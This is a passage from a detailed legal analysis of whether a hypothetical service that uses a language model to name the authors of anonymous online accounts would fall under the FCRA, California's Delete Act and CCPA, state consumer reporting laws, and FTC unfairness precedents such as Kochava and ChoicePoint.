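The outcome could depend on where the data came from. ZwillGen suggests that if most of the data came from employers, a court might see the software as part of an employer's own decision-making. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) also raises the exclusion for transactions or experiences, and questions whether Eightfold assembles information for the purpose of supplying consumer reports.

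Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that Eightfold moved the case to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on August 4, 2026. She had not ruled by September. The court is in northern California, so *Zabriskie* binds it, which probably helps Eightfold.

A win for Eightfold might not help the example integrator much. Eightfold says its platform uses data that candidates share intentionally or that employers provide. The integrator, however, starts with posts the nurse never gave the employer and then buys more data. If the judge decides Eightfold is an agency, the integrator will find it very hard to argue that it is not one.

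### The rule that would have covered more data brokers

In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the FCRA, proposed a rule that would have settled several of these arguments. According to Kuehn and colleagues, the rule would have widened the definition of a consumer report in four ways.

Information about a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income tier would have counted as a consumer report, whatever the buyer wanted it for. That could have included the income estimates that brokers sell to marketers.

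Any information would also have counted as a consumer report if the recipient used it for an FCRA purpose, even if the seller neither expected nor intended that use. The change would have removed the defence that succeeded in *Kidd*. A data seller could have broken the law because a customer broke their contract. That would have been harsh on a careful seller, but it would have given the seller a strong reason to check how customers use its data.

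The CFPB proposed several options for data stripped of names. Under one, the data would have counted as a consumer report if they could be linked to a person. The others would have covered data that informed a decision about a specific person or led to that person's identification. The models in the earlier experiments matched records without names to real people.

The remaining change would have treated the sale of names, dates of birth, addresses and similar details as the sale of a consumer report if a consumer reporting agency had collected them at least partly to prepare consumer reports. If the example data seller got its addresses from a credit bureau, it would have needed a permissible purpose to sell them for the 3,000 private searches.

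The proposal also defined "assembling or evaluating" to include gathering, keeping, verifying or altering information about consumers. That definition would have made it harder for an integrator to claim to be a passive supplier of software.

The CFPB withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025, before it took effect, calling a new rule "not necessary or appropriate at this time". That month, it also withdrew a 2024 circular on background dossiers and scores that employers use. Kuehn and colleagues highlight a footnote in which the CFPB disagreed with the FTC's 1997 view of software sellers and suggested that a software provider could be a consumer reporting agency if the software itself assembled or evaluated information about workers. Fox Rothschild emphasises that withdrawing the guidance left the statute unchanged, so Kistler and Bhaumik can still make the same argument in court.

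### Permission to supply a report

If the integrator is a consumer reporting agency, it must take reasonable steps to verify who its customers are and why they want a report. It may supply a report only for a permissible purpose.

Employers must also tell the person in a separate document that they intend to get a report, and get written permission. The agency must have the employer certify that it has done both and will follow the FCRA's other employment rules. In the example, notifying the person and getting permission are nearly impossible, because the employer orders the search to find out who owns the account.

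An employer could instead ask every applicant for permission and have the integrator search only among those who agreed. This might satisfy the permission rule, although the account's real owner may not be one of those applicants. The integrator would also have to discard the name of anyone who had not agreed.

Landlords do not need the same separate document, but the prospective tenant must have started the transaction. A landlord who investigates a critical local account before its owner applies for a home has a weak claim to a permissible purpose. Law360's *Justices Won't Weigh Consumers' Role In Credit Checks* reports that the Supreme Court, in a case about a solar panel sale, declined to decide whether a company can run a credit report before a potential customer starts a transaction.

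### Maximum possible accuracy

An agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when it prepares a report. An error alone does not breach this duty, because a careful agency can still make mistakes. The person suing must show that the procedures were unreasonable.

The example integrator's cutoff for giving a name is one of those procedures. A stricter cutoff would prevent most of the wrong names, so an integrator that chose a looser one to sell more reports would have trouble defending that choice as reasonable. Citing the model provider's published test scores would not help much if those tests covered easier searches.

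Litigation against the credit bureau Equifax suggests that calculated outputs are not automatically exempt from this accuracy duty. Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* describes an error in 2022 that changed some people's credit scores by 20 points or more. Equifax argued that it could reasonably read the duty as not covering scores. According to Duane Morris, the judge distinguished the cases Equifax relied on, because the companies in those cases had reported the scores correctly, even if the scores were misleading. The judge let the claim that Equifax had wilfully broken the law go ahead. Equifax later agreed to pay $100 million, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

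The Equifax error was a coding mistake, and there was a correct score to compare it with. Attributing the posts to the nurse is also either right or wrong, as is the label "recently divorced". A label such as "unreliable" is much harder to test, and an integrator could argue that it is an opinion with no accurate version. This gives companies an incentive to replace specific claims with vague ones, which may harm an applicant just as much.

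The CFPB left one relevant piece of guidance in place in 2025, an opinion on obviously false data, such as dates that contradict each other. An integrator that bought a file like the one with six different ages for the same person could not simply pass all six on to a customer. Software can easily catch such contradictions, but a wrong attribution may be consistent with every record attached to it.

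The FCRA also bars agencies from reporting most negative information more than seven years old, with an exception for criminal convictions. This rule is hard to apply to a model's inferences. Suppose a model processes a nine-year-old post about an unpaid debt and infers that the nurse is bad with money. The report would include the new inference but not the old debt it was based on. To comply, the integrator would probably have to filter out old material before the model processes it, because it may not be possible to trace each inference back to particular posts afterwards.

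### Seeing the file

People can ask an agency what is in their file, where the information came from, and which employers have obtained a report on them in the past two years. For someone the service has named, this may be the only way to learn that an employer connected them to an anonymous account.

The integrator would have to decide what the "source" of an attribution is. Answering "a language model" would be useless to the nurse, who needs to know which posts and web pages led to the name. To tell her, the integrator would need to save the posts, search results and candidates it considered as well as the finished report, although storing them creates another sensitive file about the nurse.

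The FCRA does not require agencies to include credit scores, or "any other risk scores or predictors", when they disclose a file. An integrator might use this exception to withhold the model's confidence score, or even claim that every inferred trait is a predictor. The argument is plausible for a number estimating the risk of a missed rent payment, but not for "this person wrote these posts", which is a statement about the past.

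Disclosure can also expose someone else. If the service wrongly attributes one nurse's posts to another, the second nurse's file contains those posts, and perhaps enough detail to work out who wrote them. The real author may request a file and find nothing, because the integrator stored everything under the other nurse's name.

### Disputing an inference

When a person disputes something in a file, the agency must investigate for free, generally within 30 days. It gets up to 15 more days if the person sends relevant new information during that period. The agency must correct or delete information that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify.

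In an ordinary dispute, a credit bureau asks the bank that reported a debt to check its records. A data seller can similarly check an address or a criminal record. If the integrator is a consumer reporting agency, the data seller may be a "furnisher", which Law360 defines as a company that gives agencies consumer information for their reports. Furnishers have their own duties to provide accurate information and to investigate disputes reasonably.

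No bank or data seller has a record showing that the nurse owns the account; the model inferred it. Running the model again would not verify the inference, because the same posts may lead to the same mistake. A different answer would only show that the model is inconsistent. A second model might help, although the same clues could mislead it.

A real investigation would need evidence from outside the model. The integrator could look for a public page where the nurse links to the account, or for posts written at times when the nurse was demonstrably elsewhere. The website hosting the account may have the owner's email address, but it has no obvious reason to share it with an integrator. A wrongly named person would also find it hard to prove that they did not write the posts.

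Under the rule on unverifiable information, the integrator must delete the attribution if it cannot find independent evidence for it within the time limit. The nurse does not have to prove who wrote the posts. In practice, integrators would have to delete many disputed attributions, including some that were correct.

A deleted match may reappear when another employer submits the same account. The FCRA restricts agencies from putting deleted information back and requires reasonable procedures to prevent it from reappearing. The integrator would need to check a list of rejected matches before issuing each new report. It would also need to secure that list, which would identify people whom the service had linked to anonymous accounts.

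Consumer reporting agencies have already faced claims over weak investigations and deleted information that reappeared. Orrick (2025) describes a case in which the CFPB accused a company of sending disputes to the original source and accepting whatever came back, while ignoring other relevant information. The judge dismissed the unfair-practice claims for lack of a substantial injury but allowed the FCRA claims to continue. A company that sent a disputed attribution back to the same model could face much the same criticism.

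No general rule sets how thorough an investigation must be. Law360 cites a 2025 Second Circuit decision, *Suluki v. Credit One Bank*, which held that reasonableness depends on the context and is generally for a jury, or a judge deciding the facts, to determine. The 30-day rule has no exception for cheap products, even though an integrator charging a few dollars per report could make a strong commercial argument that a long investigation would cost more than the sale brings in.

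### Telling the person about a decision

Customers have duties too. Before rejecting an applicant because of a consumer report, an employer must give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights, so they can respond. After the decision, the employer must send an adverse action notice that identifies the agency and explains how to get a free copy and dispute errors. Landlords must also send an adverse action notice, but they do not have to provide a copy of the report beforehand.

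These rules work well when a report wrongly says that an applicant has a criminal conviction, because the applicant can see that the conviction belongs to somebody else and say so. They are less useful when a report attributes online posts to the applicant. An applicant who receives 20 pages of a stranger's posts can deny writing them, but the employer has little way of knowing whether to believe the denial. If the applicant did write the posts, they must choose between admitting it and lying.

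An employer may also prefer not to reveal that it searched for the owner of an anonymous account. Employers reject most applicants without giving reasons, so a missing notice is hard to detect. The applicant would probably learn of the report only by requesting their file from the integrator, which few people would know exists.

If the service names someone who never applied for the job or home, the customer makes no adverse decision about that person and owes them no notice. The report could give that person's home address and link them to a stranger's posts without anyone notifying them.

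## Checking state data broker laws

Whether the FCRA applies depends largely on why a customer wants a report. State data broker laws depend more on what the seller does, so they can cover the 3,000 searches for private individuals even if the FCRA does not. Cloudwards' *California Launches DROP, a Free Data Broker Information Deletion Platform for Residents* lists four states that require data brokers to register: California, Oregon, Texas and Vermont. (Connecticut passed its own law in 2026, which has already drawn a lawsuit.)

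California's Delete Act of 2023 goes further than any other state data broker law. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which now calls itself CalPrivacy, enforces both the Delete Act and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law.

Both statutes protect only Californians, so they don't cover a nurse who lives near Dayton, Ohio. About one American in nine lives in California, so if the example service's 10,000 searches reflected the US population, about 1,100 would concern Californians. The integrator could not tell which ones until the model output a candidate name. From here on, we assume that the nurse lives in Sacramento.

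### Whether the integrator is a data broker

Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.99.80*, a company is a data broker if it knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. CPPA's *Text of Regulations*, in force since January 2026, limits direct relationships to people who intentionally interacted with the company to get or learn about its products or services. The nurse has never dealt with the integrator, so they have no direct relationship.

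The integrator's lawyer might contest the word "collects", because the model produced the name rather than copying it. California's attorney general rejected a similar argument in *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), reasoning that the CCPA covers information collected *about* a consumer as well as from one, including inferences a business creates itself. The integrator also gathers posts and buys records, so the argument would not help it much anyway.

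The company must also be large enough, or dependent enough on data sales, to count as a "business". One test is whether it buys, sells or shares the information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, which the example integrator probably does not. Another is whether it earns at least half its revenue from selling personal information, which the integrator would easily meet. The CPPA applied this second test to a people-search site in 2025 (*In the Matter of Background Alert, Inc*).

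The Delete Act exempts a company "to the extent that it is covered" by the FCRA. If the integrator accepts that it is a consumer reporting agency for employers and landlords, it may be exempt for those 7,000 searches, though not necessarily for the 3,000 private ones. If it denies this, it loses the exemption, and the Delete Act can apply to every search about a Californian.

The registration form makes it harder for a company to claim that the FCRA covers its data in one dispute and deny it in another. A registering broker must estimate what proportion of the data it collects and sells falls under the FCRA, and the employee who files the form certifies it under penalty of perjury. If an integrator answers "70%", anyone suing it under the FCRA could cite the form.

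### Registering and disclosing sales to AI developers

A business that acted as a data broker in one year must register by January 31 of the next. The annual fee is $6,000, and WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026) reports that the agency is raising it to $9,500. A broker that fails to register owes a fine of $200 a day, or $73,000 for a full year, plus the unpaid fees and the agency's costs.

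California's *Senate Bill No. 361* (SB 361, 2025) expanded what data brokers must disclose. They now have to state whether they collect details such as immigration status, union membership and sexual orientation. They must also state whether, in the past year, they sold or shared data with foreign actors, government bodies, law enforcement (unless under a subpoena or court order) or the developer of a generative AI system. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" such a system.

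A data seller that licenses its records to a model provider for training clearly has to disclose the sale. The integrator pays the model provider to process posts, which is probably not a sale of data. It might become one if the provider offered a discount in return for keeping the posts, because California law treats an exchange of data for any valuable consideration as a sale.

An integrator that trains an open-weight model further on its own examples may be a developer itself, because it has substantially modified the model. The data seller would then have to disclose that it sold data to that integrator.

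The disclosure is a yes-or-no answer. It does not identify the AI developer or show whether the developer wanted the data for training or for looking people up. The nurse could learn from the public registry that a data seller deals with AI developers, but that would not identify the integrator.

Brokers also have a poor record of following the rules. TechInformed describes a 2026 study in which only 9.2% of 522 registered brokers fully complied with California's transparency requirements. In the researchers' separate audit of 250 brokers, 43% made it impossible for people to use all their privacy rights. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that incorrect information in the registry carries a penalty of $200 a day, whether or not the error was deliberate.

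### Deleting on request

Bonta and Lee describe the CCPA's right to delete as covering information that a business collected from the person. That right doesn't help the nurse, who gave the integrator nothing. The Delete Act covers all personal information related to the person, whoever supplied it, with some exemptions. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) announced further legislation in September, which may narrow the gap between the two statutes.

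Californians make these requests through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). It opened on January 1, 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on August 1. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), one request reaches more than 600 brokers. The process has four steps:

1. The platform checks that the person lives in California, and the person enters details such as a name, date of birth, ZIP code, email address and phone number.
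2. The platform hashes these details, which means turning them into scrambled codes that are always the same for the same input.
3. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the codes, hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
4. Within 45 days of receiving a request, the broker deletes the personal information connected to any match, including inferences, and directs its service providers to do the same.

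A request can therefore take about 90 days to have full effect. If one detail matches several people in the broker's records, the broker must stop selling information about all of them. If an integrator's model provider counts as a service provider, the integrator would also have to tell the provider to delete any of the nurse's information that remained in the provider's logs.

In California, a data broker owes $200 per day for each deletion request it fails to honor. More than 450,000 people had made requests by about August, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. A broker that held records on all of them and ignored their requests could face fines of $90 million a day.

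The integrator would face much smaller fines than the data seller. At the Hacker News rates, it would name about 7,430 people a year, perhaps 830 of them Californians. About 1.1% of Californians have used DROP, so the integrator would hold reports on roughly nine people who had asked for deletion. Ignoring all nine requests for 30 days would lead to $54,000 in fines. The number of requests could be higher, since people who post anonymously may be more likely than most to use DROP. The fines would still give the data seller a much stronger reason to comply, even though the integrator's reports may be more dangerous.

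Delete Act fines go into a state fund that supports the registry, so the nurse receives none of this money. Bonta and Lee note that individuals can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches. New Jersey's Daniel's Law, by contrast, lets judges, police officers and some other officials sue companies that keep publishing their home addresses.

### Whether public information is exempt

California's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information. The exemption originally covered government records, such as property records and professional licences. A 2020 ballot measure extended it to information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. The nurse posted on a public website, so the posts themselves are probably exempt.

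The integrator would naturally like the exemption to cover everything the model concludes from them. But the definition of personal information also includes inferences used to create a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. Bonta and Lee read this as setting two conditions:

- The business draws the inference from one of the kinds of information the definition lists, which include online activity, employment and property records. It does not matter whether the source was public or private.
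- The business uses the inference to create a profile, or in other words to predict something important about the person.

Their examples of inferences include "married" and "homeowner", so "recently divorced" clearly counts as one. They contrast these with a business that works out a customer's nine-digit ZIP code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it. An integrator could argue that attribution is a similar technical step, but the comparison is weak because the integrator keeps the name and sells it with a description of the account holder's life.

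If both conditions hold, the business must disclose the inference when the person asks for their data, even if it does not have to disclose the public records behind the inference. The opinion has no equivalent of the FCRA's exception for "risk scores or predictors", so the nurse might get more from a CCPA request than from an FCRA file.

A business can withhold trade secrets, but it must prove they are trade secrets and explain why it is withholding them. Bonta and Lee distinguish between a secret algorithm and its conclusion about one person. The integrator could keep its prompts and cutoff secret but would probably have to disclose its conclusion that "this person wrote these posts".

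The opinion does not settle the matter, because courts can disagree with an attorney general. It also discusses government records in detail but not social media posts. An integrator could argue that people have less reason to object when a company draws conclusions from something they published themselves. But the nurse published the posts without a name and never publicly connected them to one, which seems hard for an integrator to answer.

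In the Background Alert case, the privacy agency adopted the attorney general's view of inferences. The company sold reports compiled from public birth, death, arrest, marriage, divorce and licensing records. It advertised that it searched these records for "patterns", including "alarming patterns", and listed people who "may somehow be associated with" the person in the report, such as roommates or girlfriends.

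The CPPA reasoned that Background Alert had to infer these relationships, and that the inferences were personal information even though the records were public. Background Alert admitted the facts. Kelley Drye's *California Privacy Protection Agency Ramps Up Data Broker Oversight* also emphasises the difference between records and inferences. A people-search site that passes on a marriage record unchanged may still be exempt, but an integrator that uses a language model to interpret posts sells inferences in almost every report.

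### When the model infers a deleted fact again

Suppose the nurse uses DROP, and the data seller deletes its records of the nurse's employer, relatives and address. A few weeks later, an employer submits the anonymous account to the integrator. The model again infers from the posts where the nurse works and which part of the city they live in.

In principle, the law protects the nurse. After deleting someone's data, a broker may not sell "new personal information" about that person unless an exemption applies. A broker that found no match for someone on the deletion list must keep the list and check newly collected records against it before selling them. If the integrator is a data broker, it should check the name the model infers against the deletion list and withhold the report if the nurse is on it.

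The integrator would have difficulty recognising the nurse in DROP's lists, which identify people by details such as an email address, a phone number, or a combination of name, date of birth and ZIP code. The model has produced only a name, "mid-thirties" and "Sacramento", which aren't enough for a match. The integrator would normally get the missing details from the data seller, but the seller has just deleted them at the nurse's request. One company's compliance can therefore stop the next from recognising the same person.

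The integrator might then record "not found" and sell the attribution without an address. The regulations require brokers to standardise their data to improve matching, so that "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez", but not to find a missing birth date. An integrator could search the web for one, but it would then be collecting more data about someone who had asked companies to hold less.

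CalPrivacy's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), which went to the agency's board in August, would require each broker to keep a suppression list of everyone who has made a request. Brokers operating now would also have to complete an audit report by November 2028. These changes would make the rule harder to ignore, but the lists would use the same kinds of details, so the matching problem would remain.

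The public-information exemption creates another gap. If the nurse owns a home, a data seller might keep selling the address from county property records, because the raw record may not count as personal information. An integrator could also argue that the deletion rules don't cover inferences from exempt public posts, because the rules cover inferences based on "personal information" and those posts are not personal information. The agency's reasoning in Background Alert suggests that it would reject this argument, but that case ended in a settlement, which does not bind other companies or the courts.

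The real author's deletion request also does not protect another nurse whom the model wrongly names, if that nurse has never used DROP. If the employer does its own investigation of the account with a downloaded open-weight model, nobody sells the resulting inference, so the employer is not a data broker.

### Enforcement in California

California's privacy agency has brought more than a dozen cases against data brokers, mostly for failing to register. Background Alert registered 250 days late, and only after investigators contacted it. Instead of paying a fine of $200 a day, or $50,000, the company agreed to stop operating as a data broker for three years. It must pay the $50,000 if it breaks the agreement. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Shuts Broker for Registry Failure* (2025) reports that this was the agency's first attempt to shut down a business for not registering.

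*In the Matter of LocateSmarter, LLC* (2026), a CalPrivacy settlement from August, has the largest fine among the registration cases described here. LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, sold Social Security numbers, addresses and employment details, and labelled people who had filed lawsuits as "litigious". It agreed to pay $30,600 for missing the January 2026 registration deadline, plus the $6,000 fee.

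LocateSmarter also paid $79,890 under the CCPA because its opt-out form required a mailing address and the last four digits of a Social Security number. Only a handful of people had ever used the form. The company paid $116,490 in total, and CalPrivacy (2026) describes the case as its first against a data broker under both statutes. None of the money was for the "litigious" label, although the agency treated the label as an inference.

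The closest case to the example service is CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of SalesIntel Research, Inc* (2026), also from August. SalesIntel advertised a product that "de-anonymizes your website traffic" and supplies visitors' phone numbers and verified email addresses. Like the example integrator, the product connected anonymous online activity to contact details. But it was for sales teams, and the order does not mention a language model.

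SalesIntel admitted that it was a data broker, but neither admitted nor denied the agency's description of its products. The order required it to pay, register on time in future and process deletion requests, but did not forbid it from identifying website visitors. The order expressly does not authorise conduct that breaks other laws, though an integrator could still read it as permission for registered brokers to keep naming people.

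Two other cases involved sensitive or inferred data. PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists* reports that Datamasters sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. Cybba, a Boston company, sold location data and inferences for advertising, according to CalPrivacy (2026).

| Company | Registration failure | Payment or penalty |
|---|---|---|
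| Background Alert | 250 days late | Three-year shutdown, or $50,000 |
| Datamasters | About 224 days | $45,000 |
| LocateSmarter | Missed the 2026 deadline | $116,490, including the CCPA fine and registration fee |
| Cybba | Missed the 2025 deadline | $52,400 |
| SalesIntel | 149 days | $36,400, including $6,600 for the registration fee |

None of these fines was for ignoring a DROP request, because brokers did not have to start processing requests until August 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* warns that such fines could be far larger, because they grow with the number of requests and days.

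### State consumer reporting laws and preemption

Vermont, Texas and Oregon also keep registries, but California was the first to offer a single deletion request. A registry alone is of limited use to someone who doesn't know that an integrator has named them. About half the states also have their own consumer reporting statutes.

*What States Can Do to Regulate Data Brokers*, published in May 2026 by the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), proposes using these statutes to replace the federal rule that the CFPB withdrew. A state whose definitions are as broad as the FCRA's could issue regulations or guidance explaining that those definitions cover data brokers. A state with a narrower statute, or none, could pass its own version of the Delete Act. The NCLC also suggests that state attorneys general sue brokers that meet the existing definitions.

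The effect on the example service would vary a lot:

| State | Consumer reporting law, according to the NCLC | Likely effect on the example reports |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Similar to the FCRA, but a consumer report needs no particular purpose | Could cover reports for all three kinds of customer |
| California | One statute for credit information, another for character, reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living | The second statute fits the reports' content |
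| Texas | Only companies that spread credit information | Probably none |
| Ohio | Only information used for insurance | None for jobs or housing |
| Oregon | None listed | None |

The FCRA may not cover a private individual's search for a former partner, but Vermont's law has no purpose requirement, so a report from that search could be a consumer report there. The integrator could still argue that it is not a consumer reporting agency, which Vermont defines much as the FCRA does. Ohio's law does not help the nurse near Dayton in the original example, because it covers neither hiring nor renting.

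The main legal objection to the proposal is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The FCRA generally allows states to add protections, but it bars them from setting their own requirements on certain subjects, including how quickly an agency must act on a dispute and, with exceptions for some older state laws, what a consumer report may contain. A state law that gave integrators ten days to investigate a disputed attribution, instead of the federal 30, would probably be preempted.

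The NCLC calls the preemption rules "messy and complicated", but argues that they probably would not stop a state from clarifying which companies its own statute covers. That reading is reasonable because deciding who counts as an agency is different from setting a new deadline, but it would not protect every duty that comes with being covered. The CFPB has taken a broad view of preemption in recent guidance, which the NCLC disputes, so a state that adopted the proposal would probably be sued.

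An integrator would have some trouble suing on the ground that the FCRA shields it from state rules. Its best defence under the FCRA is that it is not a consumer reporting agency, but a company outside the statute has a weaker claim to that shield. According to the NCLC, such a company also gives up the FCRA's partial immunity from claims such as defamation and invasion of privacy.

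## What federal regulators have punished in data sales

An integrator that avoids both the FCRA and the state data broker laws is still subject to FTC enforcement. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by most businesses, whatever they call their products. Only the FTC can enforce it, so the nurse can complain to the agency but cannot sue under the statute.

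A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. Under a long-standing FTC policy quoted in the Federal Register's *Gravy Analytics, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), a seller is liable if reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false. Suppose the example integrator advertises "90% accuracy". A landlord could easily misread that claim, because it could be true of the names the service gives but would leave out the accounts it cannot identify and any errors in the purchased records.

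In August 2026, the FTC finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over false claims about "Active Listening", a marketing service that supposedly ran on AI. The firms will pay $930,000 in total (FTC, 2026). The alleged victims were the firms' own customers, so an integrator that oversells its model to employers could face a similar case even if no one investigates what happened to the nurse.

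### The unfairness test and the Kochava case

A company can tell the truth about its product and still act unfairly. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC must show three things about an unfair practice:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

Kochava, an Idaho data broker, fought the FTC over this test for almost four years. The FTC alleged that Kochava sold location data from about 125 million phones a month, accurate to within 10 metres. The company also advertised profiles of more than 300 million people, with up to 300 details each, and lists of people who shared a trait, such as pregnancy. Kochava denied that customers could buy all of these products and link them together.

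The FTC argued that the sales invaded people's privacy and exposed them to stigma, discrimination and violence by whoever bought the data. Judge Lynn Winmill accepted both theories in principle but dismissed the first complaint in 2023 because the FTC had not alleged a significant enough risk. The agency filed again, citing examples of people harmed through similar data from other companies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho let the case continue in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024).

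Two parts of that ruling work against integrators. Kochava argued that any harm would come from unknown third parties, but Winmill held that a company can cause an injury by creating a significant risk that others will inflict it. Kochava also argued that its data revealed things about people only by inference, but Winmill gave this little weight because Kochava allegedly drew the inferences itself and sold a "360-degree perspective" on each person, rather than scattered facts that buyers could lawfully find elsewhere. An integrator's report combines inferences and records in much the same way.

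Kochava tried again, arguing that the statute covers only tangible injuries and only practices that break some other established law or policy. Winmill rejected both arguments in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had accepted the second argument in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), so the FTC has good reason to sue elsewhere.

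Meal's *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* criticises the Kochava rulings. Kochava used the article to argue that only tangible injuries count, based on a 1993 Senate report which says that emotional impact alone does not make an injury unfair. Judge Winmill answered that some intangible injuries, such as invasions of privacy, are not subjective. That seems the better reading, since Congress wrote "substantial" and not "tangible". These rulings decided only whether the case could proceed, and the parties then settled, so no court found that Kochava's sales were unfair.

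### Applying the test to the example service

The FTC could point to harm to applicants who have a stranger's posts held against them and to people whose abusive former partners learn their home address. Kochava allegedly held data on far more people than the integrator would identify in a year, but a report linking an anonymous account to a home address probably puts each person at greater risk.

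The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the closest precedent for naming the wrong person. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice. An integrator that never tests its model on accounts like the ones its customers submit would be open to the same criticism.

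The integrator would have a weak argument that the nurse could have avoided the injury by not posting. The nurse took the obvious precaution of leaving out their name and could hardly have known which of the remaining details would identify them. The argument would be even weaker against the wrongly named nurse, who posted nothing.

The benefits are harder to dismiss, since an employer may learn that an applicant has threatened colleagues, and a private individual may find out who is harassing them. In the Kochava case, Winmill compared the injury with the cost of the remedy the FTC wanted, which was safeguards rather than closure of the business. The same comparison would hurt the integrator because, at the matching test's rates, a stricter cutoff would remove most of the wrong names and only about a sixth of the right ones. Many of the right names removed would belong to people with good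 reasons to stay anonymous.

The test therefore seems to favour the FTC when a seller names the wrong person or sells to private individuals without vetting them. The FTC would have more difficulty showing that it is unfair to sell an employer a correct attribution based on public posts.

### ChoicePoint and unvetted buyers

The FTC's 2006 case against the data broker ChoicePoint concerned its sale of personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. The buyers lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as their addresses, according to eWeek's *ChoicePoints Data Breach Fine Sets Record*. Law enforcement subpoenas had alerted ChoicePoint to fraudulent activity as early as 2001, but it did not tighten its checks. The sales led to 800 cases of identity theft, as CNN reported in *ChoicePoint to pay $15M in fines* (2006).

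ChoicePoint had also told the public that every customer completed "a rigorous credentialing process". Pinsent Masons' *Record fine for ChoicePoint data breach* explains that the FTC treated such statements as deceptive. An integrator that promises to vet its customers but doesn't could be liable for the deceptive promise as well as for the sales.

The company paid $10 million in civil penalties, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million for consumers, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to check who its subscribers were, audit how they used reports, and obtain outside security audits every other year until 2026, according to the FTC.

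These checks would catch an impostor but might not stop a stalker, who can show a genuine driving licence and pay with a card in their own name. For its 3,000 private searches, the integrator would need to know why the customer wants the report. Customers can easily lie about that, so the integrator may be unable to sell to private individuals safely.

### The location data cases

The FTC settled with four other location data companies in 2024. According to Captain Compliance's *FTC Bans Data Broker Kochava from Selling Sensitive Location Data*, X-Mode Social sold data about movements near sensitive places, and some of its data went to US military contractors. InMarket Media put tracking software into popular consumer apps and used the data for advertising.

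Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla bought or otherwise acquired their data from other sources instead of collecting it from consumers, which makes them more like the example integrator. Gravy Analytics allegedly drew virtual boundaries around places and events to list who had been there, including attendees of Christian churches in Minnesota. Mobilewalla's clients could allegedly target pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers, according to Davis+Gilbert.

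Mobilewalla also got data from advertising auctions. When someone opens an app, advertisers may bid within a fraction of a second to show them an advert, and the listing can include the phone's advertising ID and current location. This data did not name anyone, but the FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept it even when it lost the auction, combined it with other data to identify the phone's owner, and sold the result. This is very close to the example service, although Mobilewalla did it without a language model.

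| Company and year of order | Alleged conduct | Main legal theory | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChoicePoint, 2006 | Sold records to impostors | FCRA violations and deception | $15 million, checks on buyers, audits |
| X-Mode, 2024 | Sold data revealing visits to sensitive places | Unfairness | Ban on selling sensitive location data, deletion of old data |
| InMarket, 2024 | Used location data for advertising without informed consent | Unfairness | Ban on selling precise location data |
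| Gravy Analytics, 2025 | Sold sensitive data without verifying consent | Unfairness | Limits on sensitive location data, deletion of old data |
| Mobilewalla, 2025 | Kept auction data and linked it to identities | Unfairness | Ban on keeping auction data, checks on suppliers |
| Kochava, 2026 | Sold linked location data and profiles | Unfairness | Ban on selling sensitive location data, checks on suppliers |

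The two 2025 orders were settlements the FTC announced in December 2024 and finalised in January 2025. Kochava contested its case the longest. The *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, ended that case on June 25. The order lasts 10 years and requires no payment. Kochava and its subsidiary may not sell location data linked to medical facilities, religious organisations, schools, shelters or military sites unless the person has consented and the data is used to provide a service they asked for.

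Kochava got some easier terms than its competitors, which had accepted 20-year orders. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, notes that Kochava's order has the narrowest list of sensitive places in this group of cases and leaves out union offices and prisons. Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, by three former federal officials, compares the order's wording with X-Mode's. X-Mode may not sell sensitive location data "or otherwise use" it in its products, with some exceptions, but Kochava's order omits those words. A broker with Kochava's terms might keep the data, use a model to infer that someone is ill, and argue that it is selling a conclusion rather than a location.

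Under Kochava's order, if the subsidiary sells precise location data, people can ask which companies received theirs, so the nurse could discover that an integrator had bought it. However, the subsidiary can avoid naming the buyers if it passes deletion requests on to them instead.

### Whether an inference can be unfair

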